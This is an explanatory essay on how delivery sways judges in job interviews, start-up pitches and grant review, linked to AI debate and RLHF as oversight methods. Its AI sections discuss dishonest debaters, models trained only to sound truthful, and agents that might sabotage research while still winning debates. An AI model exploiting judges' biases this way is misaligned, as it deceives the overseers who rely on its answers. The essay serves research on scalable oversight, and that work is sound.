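# How presentation sways judges, and what that means for overseeing AI through debate

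## What are presentation effects, and why do they matter for overseeing AI?

A presentation effect is a change in a judge's verdict caused by how a case is presented rather than by its quality. For *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews* (2018), Fiechter, Fealing and colleagues filmed four actors in mock Skype interviews for a job as a legal secretary. They made a second version of each clip that imitated a bad internet connection, with frozen frames, distorted light and background static, but kept every word audible. Across two experiments, 193 online raters scored how hirable the candidates were, from 1 to 10. Candidates averaged 6.91 in the clean clips and 6.33 in the degraded ones. In the second experiment, the researchers warned raters beforehand not to let video quality bias them, but the gap was almost the same (6.91 against 6.35).

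The *substance* is the quality that the judge ought to assess, which here is the candidate's fitness for the job. In other settings it is the merit of a research project or the truth of an answer. *Delivery* is everything about how someone presents a case that could change while the substance stays the same: tone, length, wording, order, confidence and, in this example, picture and sound.

Judges rarely see substance directly, so they rely on *cues*, observable features that stand in for it. A cue's *validity* is how well it predicts substance in a given setting, and a judge errs by giving a cue more weight than its validity supports. Fiechter and colleagues suggest that some raters may have taken a bad connection as a sign that the candidate had not bothered to test it. In their experiment that cue had no validity, because the researchers had added the static themselves. In real interviews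 it might have a little, and a judge would not be wrong to give it a little weight.

Some cues, called *identity cues*, concern who is speaking, such as the speaker's sex, looks or institution. MIT News' *Study says attractive men fare best in gaining venture capital* describes an experiment in which identical business-plan videos had either a male or a female narrator, and respondents chose the male-voiced plans 68 percent of the time. *Blinding*, or hiding the author's identity from the judge, can remove identity cues. It doesn't remove *style cues*, which are in the wording or form of the text itself. Style cues matter most for debates between AI systems, where the judge typically reads a transcript and knows nothing about the speakers.

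### Three kinds of evidence

An experiment can hold the content fixed and vary the delivery, as with the Skype clips. Because each rater sees a randomly chosen version, any systematic difference in verdicts must come from the change the researchers made. Professionals may be affected too. *The sound of intellect* (2015), a set of experiments on job pitches, found that evaluators, including recruiters, judged candidates more intelligent when they heard a pitch than when they read it.

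Changing delivery while keeping content fixed is harder than it looks, though. Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone* reports on experiments by the Yale psychologist Brian Scholl and two colleagues, in which more than 5,100 people heard scripts in clear or tinny sound. Listeners rated the people who sounded tinny as less hirable, credible and intelligent. *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (Barnstone, 2025) reran the hiring part with 248 people and found no significant difference (68.4 out of 100 for clear sound, 66.5 for distorted). Its listeners also reported understanding the distorted version less well. A judge who misses words receives less content, so even a significant drop in ratings would not have been purely an effect of delivery.

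Delivery correlates with verdicts in real decisions, where the stakes are genuine. Hu and Ma's *Persuading Investors* (2025) measured facial expression, tone of voice and diction in videos that start-up founders sent to investors, and found that warmer, more passionate pitches won funding more often. But the founders were not randomly assigned a style of delivery. If better founders also speak better, the correlation partly reflects ability that the researchers did not measure.

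An outcome test uses later results to check whether the delivery that wins approval also predicts success. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of test for discrimination in lending. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants.

The same logic applies to delivery. For example, an investor might back any company with at least a 50 percent chance of success. Good delivery may be a valid sign of quality, and an investor who weighs it correctly counts it once, when estimating that chance. Polished and plain founders then face the same threshold. If polish goes with quality, polished founders get funded more often, and those who do should perform at least as well as the plain founders who get funded. If the investor instead adds an unearned ten points to the estimate for every polished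 founder, companies with a true chance of 40 percent also get funded, and they lower the polished group's average result. So if polished founders are funded more often but do worse, the investor is probably giving delivery too much weight.

Among funded companies, those with more positive pitches later did worse. Hu and Ma favor the explanation that investors hold these companies to a lower standard. VoxEU's *Persuading investors*, a plain-language summary of the work, explains that investors back a less positive pitch only when the company is very promising.

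This inference can fail because the test compares averages, while the bar concerns borderline cases. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give an example in which a lender applies the same bar, a 50 percent chance of repayment, to two groups. In one group 71 percent of borrowers repay, compared with 64 percent in the other, because the first group has more applicants far above the bar. Statisticians call this problem inframarginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that it can make the test's results misleading in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

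Gaebler and Goel proved that looking at approval rates and results together removes the ambiguity under one condition, which is equivalent to the monotone likelihood ratio property. As applicants' chance of success rises, given what the judge knows, the share of applicants at that level who belong to a given group must either only rise or only fall. One group is then stronger throughout, so a larger share of its members clears any given bar, and those who clear it do better on average. If the judge held both groups to the same bar, the group with the higher approval rate would also have the better results. When that group has the worse results, the judge must be holding it to a lower bar.

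The condition can fail when judges find it easier to tell good from bad in one group than in the other. In a second example from Gaebler and Goel, the first group has an approval rate of 50 percent and a repayment rate of 62 percent, while the second has rates of 38 and 67 percent. This looks like favouritism towards the first group, even though both groups face the same bar. Pitches could show the same pattern if plain speakers were easier to judge than charming ones. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition roughly holds in data on loans, law students, bail and police stops, but they compared racial and ethnic groups, not styles of delivery.

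Poor outcome measures can also make the test misleading. Judging a start-up by its later funding rounds could hide over-weighting, since the next investors may be swayed by the same charm. Survival could suggest over-weighting where there is none if bold speakers also run riskier companies, which might close more often and still earn more on average.

Unobserved quality is a problem for this comparison as well as for correlations. A founder who pitched badly and still won money probably had other strengths, which the investors may have seen but the researchers could not. These strengths may explain some of the gap in results, even if investors held every founder to the same standard. Hu and Ma do not claim a causal link between a positive pitch and poor performance.

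### Judges in AI training

Much of the training of AI systems also rewards replies that raters approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards replies that the second scores highly. If raters prefer the more confident of two equally accurate answers to a medical question, the model learns to sound confident. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way but uses an AI as the rater, for instance to pick the more helpful of two replies to a customer's complaint.

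An LLM judge is a large language model that grades outputs or decides debates. A developer might use one to mark ten thousand summaries overnight. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that LLM judges can favour longer responses even when the extra text adds no quality.

These methods become less safe as the tasks become harder for the judge to check. *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) modeled this problem on a small scale with science-fiction stories. A judge who has not read the story must choose between two answers to a question about it, while experts who have read it supply arguments and short quotations. Researchers call this set-up *information asymmetry*.

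In *consultancy*, the judge hears a single expert argue for one of two answers, then accepts or rejects the case. The expert has a 50 percent chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst-case variant of RLHF, because the expert tries to mislead the judge half the time, whereas an ordinary model may only mislead without trying to. They point out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models only to sound truthful. In *debate*, two experts defend the two answers and attack each other's arguments, so if one quotes a passage out of context, the other, who has also read the text, can supply the context.

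### The debate proposal and its premise

The idea of using debate this way comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI. Two AI agents receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each agent for winning.

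"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, but if both agents are strong and each picks its best reply, that line is evidence about all the others they could have followed.

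"AI safety via debate" makes the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the method depends on this being true. The paper treats whether it is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it is, the authors hope that both agents will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

The premise is strongest in the theoretical argument for debate, where a fast, reliable algorithm replaces the human judge. Alone, this judge can settle only problems that a computer can solve quickly (the class P). If a single agent supplies a proof to check, the judge can settle problems in the class NP. With two agents playing perfectly over many rounds, it can settle problems in PSPACE, a far larger class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length.

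For example, Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must also be false, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and so on, until they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge tests. Bob only has to identify a false count at each step, while Alice has to keep her counts consistent with a false total. Eloquence doesn't help her, because the judge settles the dispute with a calculation.

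In the paper's one formal experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was a classifier that saw only the six pixels they revealed. Here too, the debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. The classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time on random pixels and 88.9 percent after a debate.

In a debate in ordinary language, the last step is often a person's impression, which delivery can influence. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by whether the conclusion fits what they already believe. They also imagined a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, which ought to decide the debate, but the judge still believes the convincing one. A refutation wins only if the judge recognises it. Liu and colleagues have since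 tested this by varying the rhetoric in debates over the same story evidence, and verdicts moved towards the side that used rhetoric.

Current plans still rely on the premise. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Irving et al., 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage the work. One of the argument's four key claims is that an agent that does well in the debate game is mostly honest. If delivery can sway the judge, that claim is weaker, because an agent could do well without being honest.

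Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that only experiments on people could settle whether human judges are good enough for debate to work. They described debate as an amplifier. It improves the verdicts of judges who correct a bias once someone points it out, but worsens the verdicts of judges who welcome arguments that flatter their biases, because debaters trained to win will learn to supply such arguments. Debate would therefore work only with judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell offered this threshold as an intuition and said they did not know whether people are above it. They also wanted social scientists to test whether people judge better when debaters must keep to calm, factual statements, though they said the reverse might be true.

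Language models in 2019 could not yet hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play all the parts, on questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. In one of their informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

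Delivery can also make debate look more effective than it would be with AI debaters. A human liar may hesitate or sound uneasy, so honest debaters could win for reasons that would not apply to an AI. Irving and Askell suggested showing judges finished transcripts to reduce such tells. In the study by Michael and colleagues, dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw each pair of speeches only after both were submitted.

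## Do investors back the pitch or the business?

Accelerators are investors that take on groups of very young companies. Many applicants have little to show beyond an idea and a team, so the pitch is a large part of what an accelerator can judge. Hu and Ma studied applications made between 2010 and 2019 to five American accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars. The accelerators required or strongly encouraged applicants to record a short video introducing the founders and the business. Many applicants left their videos public on YouTube or Vimeo, and the researchers found 1,139 of them, with a median length of 68 seconds. The accelerators backed 97 of these companies, or 8.5 percent.

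The setting suits a study of delivery because accelerators decide only whether to invest and don't negotiate terms. Each accelerator offers the same sum, between $20,000 and $150,000, to every company it accepts in a given year.

### Scoring a pitch

Software scored the face, voice and words in each video. It took ten images per second and estimated how likely the face in each was to show happiness, sadness, anger, fear or disgust. It rated how excited (arousal) and how positive (valence) the voice sounded. It also transcribed the speech and counted terms on standard lists of positive, negative, warm and ability-related words. These lists are crude. In Hu and Ma's own demonstration of the method, the phrase "like to thank" earns two points for warmth.

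Hu and Ma then merged the scores into a single number, the Pitch Factor, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across videos. The Pitch Factor mostly reflects tone of voice, although they describe it as the overall positivity of a pitch. A score's loading measures how closely it moves with the Pitch Factor. The loadings are 0.91 for vocal excitement and 0.88 for vocal positivity, but only 0.08 for happy facial expressions and 0.06 for warm words. Even so, when online raters chose the more positive of two pitches, they picked the one with the higher Pitch Factor in nearly 90 percent of pairs.

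### What went with funding

Investors funded 12.3 percent of the pitches in the top fifth by Pitch Factor and 6.1 percent of those in the bottom fifth. Pitches that scored one standard deviation higher were three percentage points more likely to win funding, a 35 percent increase over the base rate. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average pitch and one more positive than five in six pitches.

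Positive founders might have had more to say. To check this, Hu and Ma recorded whether each transcript mentioned topics such as revenue, competitors or technology. They also estimated how novel the idea was by testing whether the script resembled descriptions of companies funded later more than those of companies already funded. Controlling for these measures reduced the effect of one standard deviation only from 3.0 to 2.7 points. Adding the founders' education and work history reduced it to 2.4.

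The accelerators also responded to the business. Pitches that mentioned revenue or profit had a 5.5-point higher chance of funding, and novel ideas also did better. Adding all the content measures raised the model's pseudo-R², a rough gauge of how much of the variation in decisions it explains, from 0.19 to 0.27. The Pitch Factor added only about 0.02, though Hu and Ma report that no other single variable explained more. Neither the Pitch Factor nor the content measures explain most of the variation.

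Words about ability had the largest effect of any single feature. A one-standard-deviation increase in them was associated with a 4.5-point lower chance of funding, which Hu and Ma found surprising because investors are supposed to be picking capable founders. Warm words were associated with a 2.9-point higher chance. Both results may reflect content as well as delivery, since a founder who spends a one-minute video on the team's competence has less time to talk about customers.

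The Pitch Factor may also partly reflect the founder's ability. Hu and Ma tested how much this could change their result, using a method developed by the economist Emily Oster. If adding good measures of quality barely changes an estimate, unmeasured quality could account for the whole effect only if it mattered far more than measured quality. In their main version of the test, the effect stayed between 1.9 and 2.3 points even when they assumed that unmeasured quality mattered twice as much as measured quality. Their most extreme assumptions reduced it to 0.6 points.

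How reassuring this is depends on how good the measured controls are. Hu and Ma found LinkedIn profiles for the presenters of only 693 companies and coded the background of the rest as missing. The accelerators had the full application form, where a founder's answers could reveal a great deal that a degree and a list of past jobs do not.

The sample is also uneven. MassChallenge received only 166 of the 1,139 applications but accounts for 56 of the 97 successful ones. Y Combinator received 713 and accepted 35. Hu and Ma compared applicants to the same accelerator, so this difference in acceptance rates can't explain the result, but the result may depend heavily on how one accelerator chooses startups. Founders who hid or deleted their videos are missing from the sample. Hu and Ma checked 527 recent videos and found that 126 had disappeared by March 2020, with no sign that either positive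 or successful pitches were more likely to disappear.

### How the companies did afterwards

Accelerators don't seem to favour positive founders because such founders build better companies, since those companies later did worse than the others. Hu and Ma followed 270 companies that had received seed money, the first outside investment in a start-up, until 2023. Companies whose founders were one standard deviation more positive were 3.3 percentage points less likely to raise venture capital later, against an average of 40 percent, and 3.8 points less likely to be listed on the stock market or acquired, against an average of 9 percent. They also had fewer employees and updated their websites less often.

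Two common doubts about outcome tests are weaker here. The enthusiastic founders went on to raise less money, but they should have raised more if later investors were swayed by the same enthusiasm. They also had fewer listings and acquisitions, the opposite of what we should see if they ran riskier companies.

A higher approval rate combined with worse results is also evidence of a lower standard, if Gaebler and Goel's condition holds. Nobody has checked whether it holds for pitching styles.

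The two halves of the study also cover different groups of investors. The funding result concerns the accelerators, which had the videos. The outcome test covers the 270 companies with seed money from any early investor. The accelerators chose only 97 companies, so at least 173 of the 270 must have got their seed money from someone else. Those investors may have met the founders in person and never seen the video. The test is therefore better evidence about early investors in general than about the people who judged these pitches.

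The size of the effect also changed between drafts, though its direction did not. An earlier draft by Hu and Ma, with results up to 2019, had outcomes for between 132 and 174 companies, depending on the measure. In that draft, a difference of one standard deviation was associated with an 8.9-percentage-point lower chance of raising venture capital, almost three times the later figure.

Hu and Ma also found worse results for positive pitches among all 1,139 applicants, including those who never received any money. If investors favour enthusiastic founders, this pattern could appear even if enthusiasm were unrelated to an applicant's quality. The calculation holds seed funding constant, so in effect it compares funded companies with each other and unfunded companies with each other. Favouritism would produce a negative relationship in both groups, because a passionate founder who wins money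 may have needed the passion to get it, and one whom investors reject despite the passion probably has an especially weak company.

The results therefore fit over-weighting well but don't prove it. Hu and Ma don't regard the ability to pitch with passion as harmful. They point to a similar pattern in executive hiring, where Kaplan and Sorensen (2021) found that boards favour candidates with strong interpersonal skills. In venture-backed companies, those executives later performed worse.

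### Women's pitches and men's

Hu and Ma describe the penalty for a less positive pitch as nine times larger for all-female teams than for all-male teams. They suggest that investors reward women who fit a stereotype of warmth.

The ninefold ratio varies with the draft and the model. In the earlier draft, one standard deviation was worth 17.0 points for women and 1.8 for men, a ratio of about nine. The later version gives 21.8 and 1.6 points when the two groups are modeled separately, but 7.4 and 1.6, a ratio below five, when a single model covers both. In the single model, the difference between women and men narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). There were 310 all-female teams, of which only about 26 would have won funding at the overall acceptance rate, so a handful of decisions could change the estimate substantially.

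In mixed teams the order reversed. The men's positivity was associated with a 6.5-point higher chance of funding and the women's with no difference, even though men and women spoke for similar amounts of time. One reading, which Hu and Ma call "very depressing", is that investors ignore women who pitch alongside men. They acknowledge that the evidence is weak, and the gap between the two estimates is not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

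### Mistaken beliefs or taste?

An investor might favour a passionate founder because they believe passion predicts success, or simply because they enjoy passionate people. To separate these explanations, Hu and Ma ran an experiment with 102 business students at Yale who had taken a course in entrepreneurial finance. Each student watched ten videos from a pool of 62, decided whether to invest in each company, and estimated the chance that it would still be in business three years after raising money. The students earned course credit for picking companies that did well and for making accurate estimates.

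On average, the students gave companies a 31 percent chance of survival. When a pitch was one standard deviation more positive, their estimate rose by 2.3 percentage points and their chance of investing rose by 10.0 points. Among companies that a student had rated equally likely to survive, a pitch that much more positive still raised the chance of investing by 6.1 points. Hu and Ma attribute this remaining effect to taste.

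They then calculated how much of the bias came from mistaken beliefs. Among companies that had really received venture funding, one standard deviation more positivity went with a 9.9-point lower chance of survival. The students expected a 2.3-point higher chance, so Hu and Ma put their error at 12.2 points. To convert this into investment decisions, they multiplied it by 1.907, the estimated effect of beliefs on the decision to invest:

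Belief share = (0.122 × 1.907) ÷ (0.122 × 1.907 + 0.061) ≈ 79 percent

That leaves 21 percent for taste. The earlier draft put the split at 82 and 18 percent.

Positivity raised the students' investment by 10.0 points in total and by 6.1 with beliefs held constant, so beliefs account for roughly 40 percent of their preference for positive pitches and taste for the rest. Beliefs' share of the measured error is larger, at 79 percent, because the error is measured against an ideal investor who knows that positive pitches go with lower survival and marks them down. Most of the error is the students' failure to do this.

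That ideal may be too demanding. The students judged companies in the pool without any prior selection by investors, whereas the 9.9-point figure comes only from companies that real investors had selected. If those investors held positive founders to a lower bar, that alone would lower survival among the positive founders they selected. A student who saw no link between passion and survival might then be right about the pool but still count as mistaken. The estimate is also imprecise and significant only at the 10 percent level.

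Hu and Ma note that taste may matter more to real investors than to students, because investors have to work with the founders afterwards. Wanting a pleasant colleague is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with whether the company will succeed.

The experiment also did not vary each founder's delivery. Students were randomly assigned videos, but each founder gave only one pitch. If the more positive founders also had clearer ideas or better products, the students may have responded to those instead.

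### Guessing winners from silent video

Chia-Jung Tsay, a management professor, ran 12 studies in which she gave investors different records of pitch competitions, such as silent video or sound alone, and asked them to guess who had won. Investors who saw only silent images guessed best, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *The Key to Attracting Venture Capitalists*. Wisconsin School of Business' *Entrepreneurs Need Stage Presence* (2021) concludes that stage presence influenced investors more than the content of the pitch did.

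That conclusion goes further than the guesses support. Suppose the judges in a competition read business plans and never saw the founders. Well-prepared founders would write better plans, and they would probably also stand more confidently on a stage. Someone who watched silent videos of them could then guess the winners more often than chance, even though no judge had seen anyone's posture. Successful guesses therefore show that the look of a pitch correlates with winning, but not which features the judges used.

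In Hu and Ma's data, the first second of a pitch video predicts funding as a proxy for the whole video. They calculated a Pitch Factor from only the first word of each video, about a second of footage, and it predicted funding on its own. Once they added the Pitch Factor for the whole video, the first second had no additional predictive power. Founders who start with energy tend to continue that way, so the first second can predict funding even if investors take longer to decide.

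Tsay had earlier found the same advantage for silent video in music. In *Sight over Sound in the Judgment of Music Performance* (2013), she gave people excerpts a few seconds long from the finals of classical competitions. Both novices and professional musicians identified the winner more often from silent video than from sound, though people generally say sound matters most.

Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) repeated her experiments and again found that silent video did better, but they described such judgments as "replicable effects with limited interpretability". One difficulty in interpreting them is that short excerpts put sound at a disadvantage. All the finalists play superbly, and a few seconds of audio may contain nothing that separates first place from third, whereas the judges heard the entire performance. If the best player also moves with the most assurance, silent clips could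 reveal the winner even if the judges decided entirely by ear. Pitches raise the same problem, since a viewer can take in posture at a glance but a business case takes minutes to explain.

### Same pitch, different delivery

Researchers have to vary delivery themselves to find out whether it changes decisions. The experiment with male and female narrators that MIT News described comes from Brooks, Huang and colleagues' *Investors Prefer Entrepreneurial Ventures Pitched by Attractive Men* (2014). They combined two experiments with data from three real pitch competitions in the United States, and found that investors preferred pitches by men in both the experiments and the competitions. Good looks made men more persuasive but had no effect for women.

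The competitions alone could not show whether investors preferred the men or their companies, because the men and women there were pitching different companies. In the experiments the content was the same, so the preference must have come from the speaker. An investor might still defend it as a forecast, for instance by arguing that the man's company will find it easier to raise money because other investors will favour him too. The speaker's sex would then be a valid cue only because of other people's bias.

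Sex and looks are identity cues. Jean Clarke and two colleagues studied something closer to style. In an account for emlyon business school, Clarke describes how they first watched technology entrepreneurs pitch at an investment forum in the north of England. The entrepreneurs differed in how much figurative language they used, such as metaphors and analogies, and in how much they gestured. The researchers then filmed an actor pitching in four styles:

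| Style | Figurative language | Gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Little | Few |
| Rhetorical | Much | Few |
| Demonstrative | Little | Many |
| Integrative | Much | Many |

Experienced investors each watched one of the videos, believing the pitch was real and unaware that other versions existed. The integrative style raised their likelihood of backing the business by an average of 12 percent.

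The same actor gave every pitch, so neither the founder's ability nor the quality of the company can explain the difference. But the difference may not be purely an effect of presentation. According to Clarke, the gestures helped investors picture how the product would work and made the proposal clearer. Investors who understood the product better had received more information about it, and backing a proposal because it is easier to understand could be sensible.

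Both sets of experiments show that delivery can change an investor's answer. They are weaker evidence of how often it changes real investments, because a real investor can question the founder, check the accounts and call customers before investing. The accelerator data are more realistic in that respect, but they don't separate the effect of delivery from the effect of the business's quality.

### What passion might tell an investor

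Venture capitalists deliberately look for passion. In a large survey by Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020), which Hu and Ma cite, they consistently ranked it among their top three factors in choosing companies. Starting a company involves years of setbacks, and a founder who cares deeply about it may be less likely to give up. Tsay herself told Harvard Business Review that the way founders walk on stage and present "may reflect their level of preparation and commitment". Enthusiasm could also be useful in itself, since a founder has to win over employees and customers as well as investors.

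Hu and Ma's results offer little support for these predictions about companies. If passionate founders were more persistent, their websites should have stayed active longer. If passion helped them recruit, their companies should have grown faster. Neither happened among the companies that investors chose, although the selection problem means that passion might still be a mildly good sign among applicants as a whole.

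Evidence from larger companies is mixed. Hu and Ma cite Mayew and Venkatachalam (2012), who found that stock market investors get information from executives' tone of voice in earnings calls. They also cite Dzieliński, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2021), who found that a chief executive's communication style is at best very weakly related to the company's performance.

Investors may also be responding to the preparation that tends to accompany passion. Chen, Yao and Kotha (2009) distinguished how passionate an entrepreneur seemed from how prepared, meaning how well thought out the presentation was. Venture capitalists' funding decisions were associated with preparedness but not with passion. This seems to conflict with the accelerator study, but both could be right. If passionate founders also tend to prepare more, some of the effect of preparation will look like an effect of passion in a study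 that measures passion well and preparation badly. Hu and Ma's content measures, for example, record whether a founder mentions competitors but not whether the founder has a convincing plan for dealing with them.

An investor who rewards a well-prepared pitch is partly judging the business, because a founder who has worked out the costs and can explain them has done some of the work of building the company.

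Investors can also learn something about a start-up without seeing a pitch. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2020) studied experienced entrepreneurs and investors who rated start-ups from short written summaries, without meeting the founders. Their ratings partly predicted which companies would bring a product to market in research-intensive fields such as medical devices, but largely failed to in others such as consumer software. In fields where a summary reveals so little about a company's prospects, investors have more reason to look for clues in the founder and are less likely to notice when those clues mislead them.

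## Do grant panels reward the writing or the science?

Grant reviewers usually judge a document, so a warm voice or a good camera doesn't help the applicant, but wording can still sway them. In *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019) studied a Gates Foundation programme that awards $100,000 for new ideas in global health. Its reviewers see the proposal but not the applicant's name, so they have little to judge besides the text.

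The sample was 6,794 proposals that researchers at American universities and non-profits submitted between 2008 and 2017. The foundation's 132 reviewers came from many fields, including business and government. Each read about 100 proposals per round, working alone, and could award one gold rating and up to five silver ones. Every other proposal scored zero, however good or bad the reviewer thought it. The foundation funded about 9 percent of the proposals.

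### A gender gap without names

Women submitted about a third of the proposals. Their proposals were about 15 percent less likely than men's to get a silver rating and about 20 percent less likely to get a gold. Only 5 percent of all reviews were silver and 1 percent were gold, so each gap is less than one percentage point.

Kolev and colleagues checked the obvious explanations for the gap. Women did not favour topics that scored badly, and the gap remained after adjusting for career length and publication record. Women were less likely to reapply after a rejection, and repeat applicants scored higher, but this accounted for only about 3 percent of the gap.

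Word choice explained much more. Kolev and colleagues took the 500 most common words in the proposals, leaving out words such as "and", and measured how unevenly each one appeared across ten topic areas, such as HIV, malaria and pneumonia. Their measure was the standard deviation, across topics, of the logarithm of the word's rate of use. They called the more uneven half "narrow", such as "contraceptive", and the rest "broad", such as "bacteria", which appears about equally often in every topic.

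Women used about 2 percent more narrow words than men and 1 percent fewer broad ones. Differences that small would hardly matter by themselves, but men and women also used different narrow words. Kolev and colleagues built a model that predicted a proposal's score from its words alone, and fitted it only to men's proposals so that women's low scores could not influence it. The model still predicted scores 0.14 standard deviations lower for women. Adjusting for these predictions shrank the gender gap in male reviewers' ratings by more than half, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. Narrow words accounted for most of the reduction. The 20 or so female reviewers had not rated women's proposals lower even before this adjustment.

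The model may overestimate the role of words. Reviewers gave 1,272 gold and silver ratings, which is not many for estimating the effects of 500 words, so some of the estimates probably reflect chance. Kolev and colleagues then applied the model largely to the same proposals by men that they had used to build it.

### Different words or different projects?

The labels "broad" and "narrow" do not simply separate applicants who make sweeping claims from those who keep to specifics. A commentary from the development organisation FHI 360 points out that "bacteria" counts as broad and "health" as narrow. The labels also don't line up neatly with scores, since the broad word "study" went with low scores and the narrow word "mosquito" went with high ones.

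Many of the words probably reflect what the applicant planned to do. Among HIV proposals, "latent" and "eliminate" were associated with high scores and "microbicide" with low ones. Clearing dormant virus from the body is a different project from developing a microbicide, a product that blocks infection, and rewording a proposal wouldn't turn one into the other. Comparing proposals within the same topic doesn't remove this problem, because both projects count as HIV research.

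FHI 360's author suspects that women more often propose work on contraception and that men care less about it. That would fit the finding that only male reviewers rated women's proposals lower. The men would then be undervaluing certain subjects rather than being swayed by prose. Kolev and colleagues allow for this explanation, since they list "the details of applicants' research approaches" alongside writing style as a possible source of the gap.

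On either reading, the favoured words were a poor guide to later success. Kolev and colleagues followed 500 funded applicants. Those whose broad words scored one standard deviation higher in the model later published about as many articles as the others, but about 12 percent fewer in top journals, and they won about 20 percent fewer grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Kolev and colleagues suggest that reviewers were "overly credulous" about broad claims.

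The same selection problem as with passionate founders could explain part of this. Kolev and colleagues also analysed a larger group of 1,163 applicants, which included people who received at least one good rating but no money. In this group, the shortfall in top-journal articles was close to zero, while the shortfall in NIH grants was still about 16 percent. These outcomes also cover a researcher's whole career, and one small grant may contribute little to that. The evidence that favoured words predicted worse work is therefore weak, but there is no sign that they predicted better work.

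Reviewers may also have missed a useful cue. Proposals written at a higher reading level scored no better, but the applicants who wrote them later published slightly more, including in top journals.

### Promotional words and AI drafts at other funders

The Gates programme deliberately uses reviewers from outside the applicant's field. The FHI 360 author expects specialists, such as those the NIH uses, to be better at recognising innovation. Studies of other funders have covered different features of the writing, so they don't directly test whether the pattern of broad and narrow words holds elsewhere.

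Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, measured how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", appeared in grant applications. They studied 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 from one American university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The typical application used about one promotional word in every hundred. At Novo Nordisk, applications with one more promotional word per hundred had 46 percent higher odds of funding, after adjusting for the applicant's record and the proposal's length and readability. The estimate for the two American agencies works out at about 34 percent.

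Some of these words, such as "international", "interdisciplinary" and "largest", carry information. An applicant who has the largest dataset in a field can truthfully say so. The result held when Peng and colleagues dropped up to a fifth of the words at random. That check guards against random errors in the list, but the effect could still come mainly from words that describe real strengths.

Peng and colleagues argue that promotional language reflects merit. Applications with more of it cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, a common measure of novelty. Funded applications with two promotional words per hundred also led to papers in more prestigious journals, with an average impact factor of 8.6, compared with 6.9 for those with one. Impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

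If so, promotional language is a more valid cue than the words the Gates reviewers favoured. But at Novo Nordisk, novelty itself was not significantly associated with funding, so reviewers there were probably not rewarding promotional words for the novelty they conveyed. Journal prestige is also an imperfect check, because editors and referees may like the same language.

To see how the words might work, Peng and colleagues replaced them with neutral synonyms and measured the change in tone with a language model trained to classify sentiment. Replacing all of them made 92 percent of the NIH applications less positive. But no reviewer read the altered text, and some swaps changed the meaning, such as "revolutionary" to "different".

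*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* found a similar association in more than 11,000 biomedical applications to two funders. Men used more promotional language than women, according to Healio's *Women less likely to use promotional language in research grant applications* (2024). This difference probably does not explain the Gates gap, because Kolev and colleagues checked a different list of positive and negative words and found that men and women used them equally.

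Applicants can now get fluent prose from a chatbot. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much AI had shaped the abstracts of proposals from two American universities. They compared each abstract's vocabulary with abstracts from before ChatGPT and with versions that an AI had rewritten. There were 5,700 proposals, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*. Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same researcher, so general differences in talent could not explain the results. At the NIH, proposals with high AI use (the 75th percentile) were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low use (the 25th). At the NSF there was no significant difference.

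AI-assisted abstracts were harder to read by a standard formula, so simpler prose doesn't explain their advantage at the NIH. They also resembled recently funded work more closely. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian speculates that reviewers may favour incremental projects that promise several papers, and that AI helps applicants present their work that way. Researchers might also use AI more often when proposing safe projects. Among funded NIH projects, those with high AI use produced about 5 percent more papers but not significantly more highly cited ones. Reviewers may therefore have been responding to a real difference in productivity, though not necessarily in importance.

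### Changing only the writing

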